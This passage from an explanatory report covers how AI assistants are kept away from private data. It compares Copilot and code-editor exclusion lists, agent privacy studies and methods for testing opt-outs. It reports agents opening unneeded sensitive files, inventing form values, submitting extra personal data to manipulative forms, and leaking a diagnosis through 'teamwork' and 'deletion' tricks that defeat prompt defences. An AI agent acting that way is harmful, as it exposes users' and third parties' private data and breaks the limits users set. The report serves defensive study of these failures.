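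Restricted SharePoint Search takes the opposite approach and limits Copilot to a list of approved sites. This is safer for an organisation that has not reviewed its sites, because a forgotten site stays out unless someone adds it. But the list can hold only 100 sites, according to Practical 365, and the feature limits ordinary search as well. People can still use Copilot with files they own or have opened before, according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*. Microsoft offers the feature as a temporary measure while an organisation reviews its access rights.

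### File exclusions in code editors

Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in files beside their code, so they need similar limits. GitHub Copilot's content exclusion lets administrators block files by name or location, such as every file called "secrets.json". According to GitHub, Copilot then makes no suggestions in those files, does not use them for suggestions elsewhere, and leaves them out of chat answers and code reviews.

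GitHub's content exclusion has several gaps. The editor may pass on indirect information about an excluded file, such as the definition of a term used in the code. The exclusion does not apply to symbolic links (shortcuts that make a file available at a second location) or to code stored on remote file systems. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* adds that a change can take 30 minutes to reach an open editor.

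The most important gap has been in the modes that give Copilot the most freedom. As of August 2026, according to GitHub's documentation, content exclusion still did not work in Copilot CLI, the command-line version, or in Agent mode in code editors, where Copilot carries out tasks by itself. GitHub closed the gap for the command line and the Copilot app on 2 September, according to its *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026).

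It is less certain whether the exclusions work in editors. Microsoft now recommends an agent for VS Code, its code editor, that is built on the same software as Copilot CLI, and it will remove the older agent by February 2027. The exclusions may therefore work there too. However, VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* warns that products built on the same software may not have the same tools or permissions. A company should test the exclusions in its own editor before relying on them.

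Cursor, a code editor built around AI, lets users list off-limits files in a file called .cursorignore. Cursor's *Ignore files* says its agent cannot open the listed files, but terminal commands and tools connected through MCP may still read them. An agent that cannot open a password file might still be able to run a command that prints its contents. In *Excluding files from AI*, on the company's forum, ManfredKellermann asked whether Cursor's promise of a "best effort" meant there was no guarantee. The reply confirmed this but called the protection "fairly robust" in practice.

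Cursor's guidance is also inconsistent. Its help page says that files listed in .gitignore, which programmers use to keep files out of shared code, are "also excluded from AI context". But a forum reply to nickredmark, in *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, says that .gitignore affects only indexing and does not stop the agent from opening the files. The same applies to Cursor's default ignore list, which includes the files where programmers commonly keep passwords. A programmer who trusted the help page could leave those files open to the agent, so it is safer to list them in .cursorignore as well.

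Other makers handle such files differently. Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, asks for approval before it views or edits a listed file, according to JetBrains' *aiignore*. This is useful if the agent occasionally needs the file, but it depends on the user reading the request. Docker's agent software finds where a path leads before checking its list, so a symbolic link cannot bypass the exclusion. It also hides the list from the agent because, according to Docker's *Ignoring files*, the list would show the agent what to look for.

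An exclusion list works only if every way of reading a file goes through the software that checks the list. A terminal command run by an agent normally has the programmer's own access rights and may bypass that check. If it does, the agent can process any file the programmer can open, even if it is on the list. Keeping passwords where the agent's commands cannot reach them is therefore safer than relying on the list.

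### Where each mechanism acts

| Mechanism | Point at which it acts | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without the EXTRACT right | When Copilot tries to take text from a file or message | The person who encrypted it; content open in Edge without browser DLP; titles |
| DLP policy for Copilot | When Copilot tries to use the text of a labelled item | Emails sent before 2025; calendar invitations; files uploaded into prompts; Channel Agent; Sent Items and Drafts during the 2026 fault |
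| Label setting that blocks content analysis | When an Office program would send text to Microsoft's services | Files can still be found; documented exceptions for Teams and browser chat; loss of other features |
| Restricted Content Discovery | When Copilot searches for files | OneDrive; documents already open; delays on large sites |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | When Copilot searches for files | Files people own or have opened before; limit of 100 sites |
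| GitHub Copilot content exclusion | When Copilot gathers code for a suggestion, answer or review | Symbolic links; remote file systems; indirect information; uncertain coverage of agents in editors |
| Cursor's .cursorignore | When Cursor's own features search for or open a file | Terminal commands; MCP tools |
| Junie's .aiignore | Before the agent views or edits a file | Users who approve requests without reading them |

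## Limits given as instructions to an assistant that acts

An exclusion list or a DLP policy is an enforced limit, because other software stops the assistant from using the content. A user can also set an instructed limit in a request, for instance by telling the assistant to work from one document and leave the rest of the account alone. Only the model's own behaviour keeps the assistant within an instructed limit. These limits matter most for an agent, an assistant that carries out a task in steps and decides which files, pages and accounts to open.

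### What an assistant may use and what it can reach

Suppose a user asks an assistant to return a pair of headphones to an online shop and gives it the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. These facts are the authorised scope, the information the user has allowed the assistant to use for the task. Because the user is logged in to the shop, the assistant can also open the full order history and the payment details. These belong to the reachable scope, which is everything the assistant can technically open. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that supplying fewer facts gives little protection if the assistant can look up the rest.

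An assistant can usually reach more than its instructions cover. Logging in to handle one order gives it access to the whole account. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires.

An assistant can exceed its authorised scope in acquiring data or in disclosing it. It acquires data when the data enters its working context, the text the model uses to choose its next step. It discloses data when it passes the data on. For example, an assistant that opens a user's order history and reads about last year's medicines has acquired that information, and it discloses the information if it then mentions the medicines in a form's comment box.

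People who worry about what the shop learns will care mainly about what the assistant discloses. For people who refused AI processing of their order history, the assistant has already broken the limit by reading it. The Copilot label fault raised the same issue, because Copilot processed protected emails even if nobody new saw them.

### What agents open when nobody attacks them

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, measured data acquisition directly. They wrote 1,182 tasks with invented records in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law. For each task, they defined in advance the minimum scope of data needed, excluding anything useful only for confirmation or context. The agents had up to six steps and eight tools for finding, reading and sending information. No attacker took part, the requests were harmless and the tools worked as described, so any extra data came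 from the agent's own choices.

Each case tests one of seven ways of exceeding the minimum scope.

| Behaviour | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name | A staff list that mentions a doctor's medical leave, opened during a check on a patient | 217 |
| Opening an unrelated file with a sensitive name | A file of passwords, opened when the user asked for a glucose level | 158 |
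| Opening the same document in another format | A spreadsheet that reveals an offshore fund, when the user asked for the Word report | 145 |
| Reading records from the wrong period | A patient's full history, when the user asked for today's vital signs | 138 |
| Requesting too many fields | A home address and national identity number, retrieved along with two blood values | 218 |
| Opening a source marked as confidential | A judge's notes, opened during a review of a case file | 163 |
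| Collecting evidence for a sensitive inference | Purchases that suggest a pregnancy, when the user asked for a loyalty balance | 143 |

Staying within scope was often easy. In the blood-test case, the agent could have finished the task by asking the database for the two values by name, but Claude Sonnet 4 used an asterisk to request the entire record.

The main measure is the content exposure rate. A case counts as an exposure if at least one tool result contained a sensitive item from outside the minimum scope:

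content exposure rate = cases with an exposure ÷ all cases

Suppose an agent works through ten cases. In two of them it retrieves one address it did not need, and in a third it retrieves a record with six unneeded items. Its rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, because the measure counts cases rather than items. An agent that refused every task would score zero, so the researchers also calculated the rate for completed tasks alone. If this agent completed eight tasks, including those three, that rate would be 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%.

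Across ten agents, the content exposure rate ranged from 6.77% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Counting only completed tasks raised each agent's rate by at most about three percentage points, so failed tasks explain little of the difference between agents.

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to expose more data. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the agents in the same order. Ten agents from four model families are too few to establish a general rule, and GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed 85.7% of the tasks, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4, but its exposure rate was only 20.56%, so an agent can evidently do most of this work while exposing much less data.

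Checking only the final answers would have missed many exposures. In one case, the user wanted to send a colleague a project update, and Claude Sonnet 4 opened a file whose name indicated that it held server passwords. The agent's answer did not mention the passwords. When the researchers then switched off its tools and asked about the file, it repeated the administrator's password.

Claude Sonnet 4 revealed a protected fact after such a follow-up question in 57.53% of cases. This measure is harder to interpret than the exposure rate because, in an average of 13% of cases, agents revealed a fact that the researchers had not detected them acquiring. The agents may have inferred the fact or taken a hint from the question.

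### Privacy instructions and warning labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to respect privacy. Zhang and colleagues tried three wordings of this instruction on Llama 3.3 70B, whose exposure rate was 29.44% without it. Asking the model to consider whether the information was private lowered the rate to 22.93%. The most detailed wording, which listed protected categories such as health and financial records, lowered it to 16.75%.

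They then gave the detailed wording to four more agents. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 20.56% to 11.77%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 48.22% to 36.47%. The rates for all five agents stayed above half their original levels. Some of the improvement may also come from refusals, because the instruction told agents to decline requests to confirm such records about a named person.

Even at GPT-5.1's remaining rate, the risk accumulates over repeated tasks. If ten tasks each carried an independent 11.77% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 71%. Everyday tasks may carry less risk than these cases, since each case contains something meant to lead the agent beyond its scope.

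Warnings attached to the data are another kind of instruction. In the 163 cases with a source marked as confidential, the agent could see the warning in the file's name and properties before opening the file, and did not need the file to finish the task. In one case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the compliance status of a clinical trial. The agent also opened a file called "confidential_assessment" and learned that a participant had wanted to withdraw but was persuaded to stay. Zhang and colleagues give no separate exposure rate for the 163 cases, so it is unclear how often agents ignored the warning.

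In 44 cases, the sensitive text itself carries a marker, such as "CONFIDENTIAL", and a ban on sharing. An agent reads this marker only after retrieving the text, so the marker is better suited to preventing disclosure than acquisition. After the follow-up question, GPT-5.1 revealed protected facts in 18% of the marked cases and 26% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed them in 61% of the marked cases and 51% of the others. The rate was at least three percentage points higher in marked cases for five agents, at least three points lower for three, and similar for two.

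The data are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that most agents treat the marker as a cue to engage with the content. The marked and unmarked cases are different tasks, and with only 44 marked cases, one case shifts the rate by 2.3 points.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested labels more cleanly by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the guidance. Each of the 55 tasks requires one missing fact, and the agent can get the same answer from the user, a public source or a confidential account. To book a ride from an airport, for example, it can ask the user for the terminal, look up the flight on a public page or open the user's travel account, which also contains passport details. The researchers tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

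| Guidance and situation | Runs in which the agent opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| No privacy guidance | 30.0% |
| Instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 28.9% |
| Label showing how intrusive each source is | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels together | 14.9% |
| Instruction and labels, with the highest and lowest labels swapped | 33.8% |
| No privacy guidance, user unable to reply | 45% |

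These figures are averages for runs in which the agent obtained a value and completed the action. The instruction had little effect alone but roughly doubled the effect of the labels. An organisation that wants its agents to avoid sensitive sources should therefore label the sources and tell the agents to act on the labels. It also needs to check that the labels are correct, because agents given the swapped labels were slightly more likely to open the confidential source than agents given no guidance.

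Urgent wording in the request had no detectable effect on average, but the user's absence had a large one. The most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the confidential source in 10% of runs when it could ask the user and 42% when it could not. That increase is a concern for assistants that work in the background while the user does something else.

Models also disclose a good deal of unneeded personal data despite privacy instructions. *ToolMinimize* (2026) measures how often models include such data in requests to tools, across 20 realistic tasks. With ordinary instructions, 81% to 88% of requests contained at least one unneeded item. The lowest rate, from GPT-4o with a privacy instruction, was still more than a third.

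### A form that asks for one fact too many

Suppose the shop's return form requires an order number that the user did not supply. The assistant could leave the field blank, ask the user, make up a number or open the order history. Cheong and colleagues call such a missing field an information gap and tested how agents respond to it.

The researchers built test websites for four tasks: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They gave the agent a short summary that lacked one required fact, but it could still reach more sensitive records. They tested six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to a browser. They ran each combination ten times.

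No one was trying to get the data in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but here the website's operator was. The operator used optional form fields with encouraging advice, rather than hidden commands or false instructions to the agent. One field asked about earlier contact with customer support and suggested that "a short summary can reduce repeat follow-up".

Average unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. This figure combines two scores for completed tasks and is not the share of runs that leaked data. The first score measures how much unneeded information the agent submitted about the user, and averaged 36.2%. The second measures how much it submitted about other people, such as relatives or travelling companions, and averaged 38.6%.

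The user's score depends on both the number of categories disclosed and their sensitivity. The product return has five categories with sensitivity weights that add up to 16, including order history (2) and support history (4). An agent that submitted those two would disclose 2 of the 5 categories (40%) and 6 of the 16 points (37.5%). The user's score would be the average of the two percentages, about 39%.

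Leaving out a required fact had the clearest effect in the product return and the medical form. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing unneeded when the summary contained every required fact, but its disclosure score rose to 58.1% when one was missing. In the job application, three models invented an email address in every run. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but they submitted false information and failed the task. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing, apparently because the advice beside the optional fields influenced them more when there was no gap to deal with.

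The paper calls the gap the main driver of disclosure, but the form's wording also had a large effect on some models. In a version of the product return without the summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 2.6% on a neutral form to 91.9% on the encouraging one, and GPT-5.4's rose from zero to 85.8%. Both Gemini models stayed at zero.

When agents were given a complete summary and a neutral form, they completed 83.3% of the tasks without unauthorised disclosure. Users can reduce the risk by supplying every fact a form is likely to require. However, they may not see the form before they hand over the task, and a website can always add another field.

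### Soft guidance, explicit restriction and a final check

Cheong and colleagues next compared two kinds of instructions for limiting the agent. The soft version said that the summary should normally be enough and encouraged the agent to avoid sensitive sources. The explicit version listed which sources the agent could use and which fields it could submit. Both told it to leave a field blank if the permitted sources did not contain the answer.

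| Instruction | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without disclosure | Completed tasks that involved disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated limit | 41.1% or 52.8% | 10.3% | 75% or 80% |
| Soft guidance | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| Explicit restriction | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

The last column follows from the other two. The first row has two values because the paper gives two completion rates for that condition.

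According to the paper's introduction, disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under the explicit restriction, which conflicts with these results. The 77% seems to be the share of all runs in which disclosure occurred or the task was not completed. In the detailed figures, the explicit restriction cut disclosure from at least three quarters of completed tasks to about a fifth, a much larger reduction than the introduction implies.

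The restriction also reduced the share of tasks completed to about 30%, partly because of how the researchers scored obedience. The restriction told agents to leave a field blank if they could not fill it from permitted sources, but a task counted as complete only if every required field was correct. In the travel booking task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 entered placeholders such as "N/A" and failed every time. A user who wanted the limit kept might have preferred that outcome, and would have been happier still if the agent had asked for the missing information.

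The explicit restriction also did more to stop agents from disclosing sensitive information than from acquiring it. In the medical task, it eliminated disclosure in the framework the researchers used for this comparison, but agents still opened sensitive records they had no permission to use.

The researchers then tried enforcing a limit by checking the form just before it goes to the website. A separate model receives the user's summary and the completed form, and marks each field as authorised if the answer follows from the summary. The software then clears any optional field that fails. Required fields always pass, so that the check does not make the task fail.

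Across three models and four tasks, the check lowered the average score for the user's information from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for other people's from 43.9% to 1.4%. The completion rate stayed at 65% because the check never changes a required field. That exemption also lets some data through. For example, GPT-5.4 put the applicant's employer and job title, which were not in the summary, into a required field about professional experience.

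The agent has already read the sensitive records by the time it has filled in the form, and the check cannot undo that. Asking the user to approve the form has the same weakness, and the user may be inclined to accept a form that looks finished. Cheong and colleagues argue that human approval would help more just before the agent opens a new source.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control covers more routes than a check on a single form, which misses the emails an agent sends and the shared documents it edits. It labels data and keeps the label attached as the data moves. If an agent combines a public timetable with a private diagnosis, the resulting summary inherits the diagnosis's label. Software then checks the label before the summary goes anywhere. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced protection.

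Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system of this kind called FlowSeal, which works as follows:

1. The system registers sensitive records, together with their owner and the people allowed to receive them.
2. When the agent reads one of these records, the software notes that the agent's context now contains protected data.
3. When the agent tries to write or send something, the software intercepts the action and looks up the recipient. It lets trusted recipients through and refuses blocked ones.
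4. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and replies only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It does not see the conversation, so the person asking for the data cannot talk it round.
5. After a refusal, the agent can ask the data's owner for consent.

The researchers tested the system against people trying to trick an agent. In their main example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to learn it. In one trick, Emily presents the disclosure as teamwork by inviting Jane's agent to fill in its part of a shared page. In another, she lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but Emily can tell that the remaining statements are true.

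An earlier defence was a detailed prompt telling the agent to check who was asking, request consent and wait for an answer. Agents with this prompt leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items under the teamwork trick and 75.6% under the deletion trick, compared with 0.5% and 2.3% with FlowSeal. Agents with a simpler prompt leaked less than those with the detailed one, at 31.8% and 54.7%, so adding rules to a prompt does not reliably make it safer. The detailed prompt took effect only if the agent recognised a request for information, and the tricks were designed to look like something else.

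The researchers also ran a small test with invented data that they had put in real Gmail and Notion accounts. The deletion trick leaked 34.7% of the items when another model only advised the agent on privacy, and none with FlowSeal.

FlowSeal guarantees that a check takes place, but the check still depends on a model's judgement. The paper proves that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless that model makes a mistake. When the researchers removed the model and let everything through to unknown recipients, leakage rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When they blocked everything instead, leakage stayed low but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks.

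### How far the results apply

All of these experiments used invented personal records to avoid exposing real people. Real accounts are messier, and researchers may not be able to guess what their owners think an assistant should open.

The researchers also decided what each agent was allowed to use. In the basic version of the form test, the agent was told to "start with" the summary but not told to use only that, and a human assistant might reasonably have looked further. Zhang and colleagues counted data as out of scope if the agent wanted it only to double-check an answer, though many people would welcome that. *OverAct* (2026), a test of 720 tasks that compares the tools an agent uses with the fewest it needs, openly adopts a "conservative privacy-first" standard. Exposure rates under such standards measure how often agents exceed a strict minimum, and users would not always object when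 they do.

Another limitation is that the newest models in the form test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the best models now available. Newer versions may not behave better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly lower exposure rate than Claude Sonnet 4 (48.22% against 51.95%), but it also completed fewer tasks.

The form test included one commercial product, DoBrowser, an extension that lets an agent operate Chrome. It disclosed the most of the three frameworks in the product return, travel and medical tasks, with scores for the user's information between 66% and 79%. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to its reading a page and acting on it in a single step, without a separate planning stage that could detect excessive requests. Like the audit of ten browser extensions, this result concerns an add-on rather than a built-in assistant, but it shows that the problem extends beyond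 laboratory prototypes.

Research on this subject is also fairly new. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) analysed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. Fewer than 8% dealt with leaks through agents, the inference of personal traits or the gathering of scattered public facts. Lahjouji and Colaco found no test that tracks an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

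### Whether better training could be enough

Training may well solve much of this. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.1's exposure rate was less than half of Claude Sonnet 4's. An assistant can therefore be useful without opening too much, and a developer that treats opening too much as a fault can probably reduce it. A better model might also notice that a form has fields for unnecessary information, or stop to ask the user a question.

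Another advantage of training over fixed rules is that a trained model can use context to judge the right scope, while a rule needs someone to have decided it beforehand. The right scope depends on what the user meant, and users rarely spell it out. For example, someone who says "start with the summary" may be happy for the assistant to look up an order number but not to read old support messages.

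One argument against relying on training is that, under the strict definition used earlier, a single summary or download within a refusal's scope violates it. GPT-5.1 stayed within its limits in 88% of cases when given the privacy instruction, which falls short of that standard, as would 99%. Training may reduce the failure rate to one that most people would accept for their shopping, but a law firm that has ruled out AI processing for a client needs the assistant to have no access to the files.

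Training also has to keep up with attackers who change their methods. FlowSeal's designers attacked a detailed prompt that had been developed through repeated rounds of attack and defence. The prompt kept leaks to no more than 3% against the tricks used in those rounds, but new tricks defeated it. A trained model could fail in the same way, because it has to recognise a request as a privacy matter before it can refuse.

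*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents from many different developers often chose tools with more access than a task required, or switched to them after a temporary error. A developer can train agents not to do this, but can also prevent it by not offering the more powerful tool.

Enforced limits can fail too, as the Copilot label fault showed, but such a fault has a definite cause, and one repair can fix it for everyone. A model's occasional failure to follow an instruction is harder to reproduce and harder to rule out afterwards.

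Instructions and training are therefore enough where a lapse would be minor and easy for the user to correct. If a user or organisation has expressly refused to let AI process certain material, that material needs an enforced limit, however good the model is.

### What enforcement costs

FlowSeal had little effect on ordinary work. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, against 75.9% with the best of the prompt-based defences and between 25% and 61% with the others. FlowSeal made each run about 37% slower than with no defence and raised the average cost from 9.2 to 10.9 cents.

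FlowSeal's larger drawback was that it often kept the agent from sharing information when sharing was appropriate. In tests where the data's owner would have agreed if asked, the agent shared the information in only 32.7% of cases with FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. With FlowSeal, it asked for consent less often, so some legitimate requests went unanswered. If Mark were willing to let a doctor see his diagnosis, an assistant that never asked him would keep it private but be of little help to him.

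Stricter limits also leave more decisions to the user, which adds to the prompts that people approve out of habit. A few broad decisions made in advance, such as keeping the assistant out of a medical folder, would interrupt people less than a question about every file.

The easiest way to enforce a limit may be to narrow what the assistant can reach before the task begins. Zhang and colleagues suggest tools that return only chosen fields, and views that contain only part of a record. In the headphones example, the shop could give the assistant temporary access to that one order. The assistant could then find the order number without seeing the rest of the purchase history, and without any further decision by the user or the model. Until the shop builds such an option, though, the assistant will keep using a login that opens the whole account.

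## Testing whether a refusal is respected

An enforced limit can fail without anyone noticing. Customers could tell that Copilot was summarising labelled emails from Sent Items and Drafts because the summaries appeared on their screens. If it had processed those emails in the background, customers would have had to run a test to find out.

"Off means off" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what should stop. A tester needs a claim that a specific kind of data does not reach a specific place after a specific refusal. An example is "after a user clears 'Enable Copilot' in Word on this laptop, no text from a Word document reaches Microsoft's Copilot servers". Intercepting a single sentence from a document on its way to those servers would disprove this claim. Excel and the spelling check need separate claims.

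The result of a test can depend on where the tester looks. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype search assistant that guessed users' health, finances and job status from ordinary searches, such as one about the side effects of a diabetes drug. When a user opted out of such guesses, the software still made them but did not save them to the user's profile. A test that checked only the profile would therefore miss the guesses the software was still making.

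In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) propose a method for auditing AI built into operating systems. Before testing, the auditor writes down the task, software version, region, account and policy settings, and every route the data could take. If the auditor cannot establish whether a route exists, the result is undetermined, not a pass. Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, applied the method to companies' documentation but ran no tests on devices.

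### Where a tester can look

| Observation point | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Model files, snapshots, search indexes, stored memories | Processing that leaves no file; the contents of encrypted files |
| Running processes | Whether a local model is running, and when | Which text the model received; all work on servers |
| Network traffic | Where data went, when and how much; its content, if the tester can decrypt it | Local processing; whatever the server does with the data |
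| Administrator logs | Which feature used which file for which user, if the product records this | Events that the maker chose not to log or that a fault left out |
| The maker's servers | Retention, training and staff access | Almost everything, unless the maker lets the tester in |

Hanff's file records showed to the second when Chrome's model arrived, but a model's presence on the disk does not prove that it has processed anyone's text. A burst of processor activity when the user opens an email is better evidence of processing, though ordinary search indexing can cause a similar burst.

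A tester can learn more from network traffic by decrypting it, as in the audit of ten browser extensions. Some programs prevent this by accepting only their maker's security certificate, so the tester sees only the address, time and size of each message. Others encrypt a request a second time for a particular server, as Apple's private cloud does. The tester can then still disprove a claim that nothing leaves the device, but cannot tell what was sent.

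Gmail messages are already on Google's servers, and a company's Outlook mail is usually on Microsoft's. An assistant can process this mail there without the laptop sending any of its text, so a network recording that shows no mail text leaving the laptop is weak evidence that the assistant didn't read it. The tester has to rely on administrator logs and on what appears in the assistant's answers. The logs come from the same company as the assistant, and a fault that skips a privacy check could also skip the log entry.

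Chung and Badhe treat outside observation as giving a lower bound on leaks. It can prove that a leak happened, but there may be others that the tester had no way to see. They would prefer records from inside the system, such as a list of the sources the software refused to open.

### A test with planted strings

A planted string is a made-up piece of text that exists nowhere else, such as "kestrel-7q4m9x". If it appears in a network recording or an answer, the tester knows exactly where it came from. A test could go as follows:

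1. Set up a new account with invented emails and files. Put a different string in each folder and document, and keep a list of them.
2. Write a script that opens the same items, types the same requests and waits the same time in every session.
3. Run the script with the AI on and check that the strings appear where the tester expects them.
4. Start recording, then refuse the AI and run the script again.
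5. Search the recordings for every string, including encoded versions.
6. Turn the AI back on and run the script once more, to check that the recording equipment still works.
7. Refuse again, install the next update without touching the settings, and repeat the session.

The recording in step 4 has to begin before the refusal. In November 2026, the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, fined the vehicle maker Polaris $910,986. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, reports that the agency found that clicking "Decline All" on the company's website itself triggered a tracker that sent personal information to Meta. A test started after the click would have missed this. Polaris neither admitted nor denied the finding.

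Searching for exact strings can miss a leak, because an assistant may paraphrase or translate what it reads. The tester should therefore plant distinctive facts as well. In an example from Chung and Badhe, an assistant prepares someone for a meeting. The work files it is allowed to use contain the string "cedar-04", while the private mail it is not allowed to use contains "orchid-17" and a fact about medical leave. Any mention of the leave is a failure, however the assistant words it. The tester can also delete the private mail and see whether the answers change.

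A new account has no history, so it cannot show what happens to data from before the refusal. It would help to also test an account that had used the assistant for a few weeks before refusing. Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem on websites. They asked whether sites delete tracking cookies after a visitor withdraws consent, and whether they tell the companies that already hold the data about the withdrawal.

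Finding no planted strings with the AI off means little unless the tester has also run a session with the AI on. If the strings do not show up in that session either, the tester is looking in the wrong place or cannot decrypt the traffic, and would also miss any strings sent with the AI off.

The comparison can also show that a refusal had an effect, even when the number of remaining cookies suggests that websites ignored it. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) found an average of 12.7 cookies per site before any choice, 50.6 after acceptance and 12.8 after software had rejected the cookie notice. Rejecting the notice therefore prevented nearly all the cookies that acceptance would have added, but left about as many as the sites had set without asking.

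Asking the assistant what it has read can't replace this test, because a model writes its reply from the text it is given and usually has no record of which files the surrounding software opened. It may also guess. In one of the agent experiments, the model's answer left out the server passwords it had just read. A planted string in a reply is strong evidence of a leak, but a reply of "I did not read your email" is only weak evidence that the email wasn't read.

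### What 300 clean sessions show

Suppose a tester runs 300 sessions with the AI off and finds no leak. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If every session has the same probability *p* of a leak and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

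The bound is just under 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of sessions.

A leak rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean sessions about 22% of the time, so the test cannot rule it out. A rate just below the 1% bound would also be consistent with the test, and an employer whose staff run 20,000 sessions a day would then have almost 200 leaks a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean sessions.

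Independent observations are hard to get. Makers can use feature flags to switch features on for particular accounts, so 300 sessions on one account may amount to a single observation of that account's features. Several accounts with 30 sessions each would be better.

Running more sessions does not help if the fault is in a place the test doesn't cover. Suppose all 300 sessions use labelled emails in the inbox, and the software has a fault like CW1226324 that exposes every labelled email in Sent Items. The test would find no leaks, and its 1% bound would be correct for the inbox but not for Sent Items.

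### A plan that covers each place

A better plan starts by listing the conditions under which the software might behave differently. A company could list six mail folders (Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, Archive, Deleted Items and a shared mailbox), four ways of using the assistant (Outlook on the desktop, on the web and on a phone, and a separate chat window) and three account types (with a Copilot licence, without one, and an administrator's). These lists give 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations.

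The number of sessions needed for each combination depends on how intermittent a fault the company wants to catch. If a fault leaks data in a share *q* of sessions, then *k* sessions will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The table gives the smallest *k* that makes this probability at least 95%.

| How often the fault leaks data where it occurs | Sessions per combination | Sessions in total |
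|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 72 |
| Half the time | 5 | 360 |
| One time in ten | 29 | 2,088 |
| One time in a hundred | 299 | 21,528 |

With slightly more work than 300 inbox sessions take, the company can therefore catch any fault on its list that leaks at least half the time. The test does not need the stricter threshold often used to allow for chance results across many combinations, because the software passes only if every combination is clean. A faulty combination has at most a 5% chance of looking clean, however many sound ones the company tests.

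A company that cannot run 360 sessions can assume that a fault depends on at most two of folder, app and account type. It then needs only 24 combinations, which pair each folder with each app and rotate the account types so that each folder and each app is tested with all three. At five sessions per combination, the total is 120. This plan can miss a fault that depends on all three factors, such as one that appears only for administrators who open Drafts on a phone.

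The list is the weak point, because an outsider may not know that the software treats a particular folder differently. The exceptions in the maker's documentation are a good place to start, but the maker's engineers could write a much better list.

California has begun to order tests with this kind of coverage. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) says Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile platforms, on both its live websites and the versions where it prepares changes. A quarterly test can leave a fault undiscovered for almost three months, so a company should also test after each update.

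### Audits of online opt-outs

The largest tests of whether software obeys refusals come from online advertising. Many concern Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that sends the signal "Sec-GPC: 1" with every request to a website. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), covered businesses must treat the signal as a request not to sell or share the visitor's personal information.

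Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, used software to visit 11,708 sites and read four records in which sites store a visitor's opt-out status. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of these records, the share that registered the refusal in every one of these records they used was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. These percentages may overstate how many sites respect the refusal, because a site can record it and still share data.

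Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, also measured what happened after a refusal. In late 2025, they used software to visit 7,896 sites four times each from California IP addresses. The first visit made no refusal. The other three each refused by a different method: Global Privacy Control (GPC), the site's own cookie controls, or standard opt-out codes that the researchers inserted into every page.

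The advertising industry has two standard codes for recording a refusal. In the GPC visits, about 47% of the sites that used each code set it to "opted out". For the newer code, this was up from 15% in April 2024, an earlier figure that Aziz and Wilson cite. Depending on the method of refusal, 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels (invisible images that notify another company of a visit) altogether, 57% to 64% loaded fewer, and 29% to 38% loaded at least as many as before.

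Aziz and Wilson searched outgoing requests for the inserted codes to see which advertising companies learned of the refusal. Half of the 20 busiest companies in this comparison received a code in fewer than 10% of requests. Even in the visits without a refusal, 82.7% of advertising companies never received a code of either kind.

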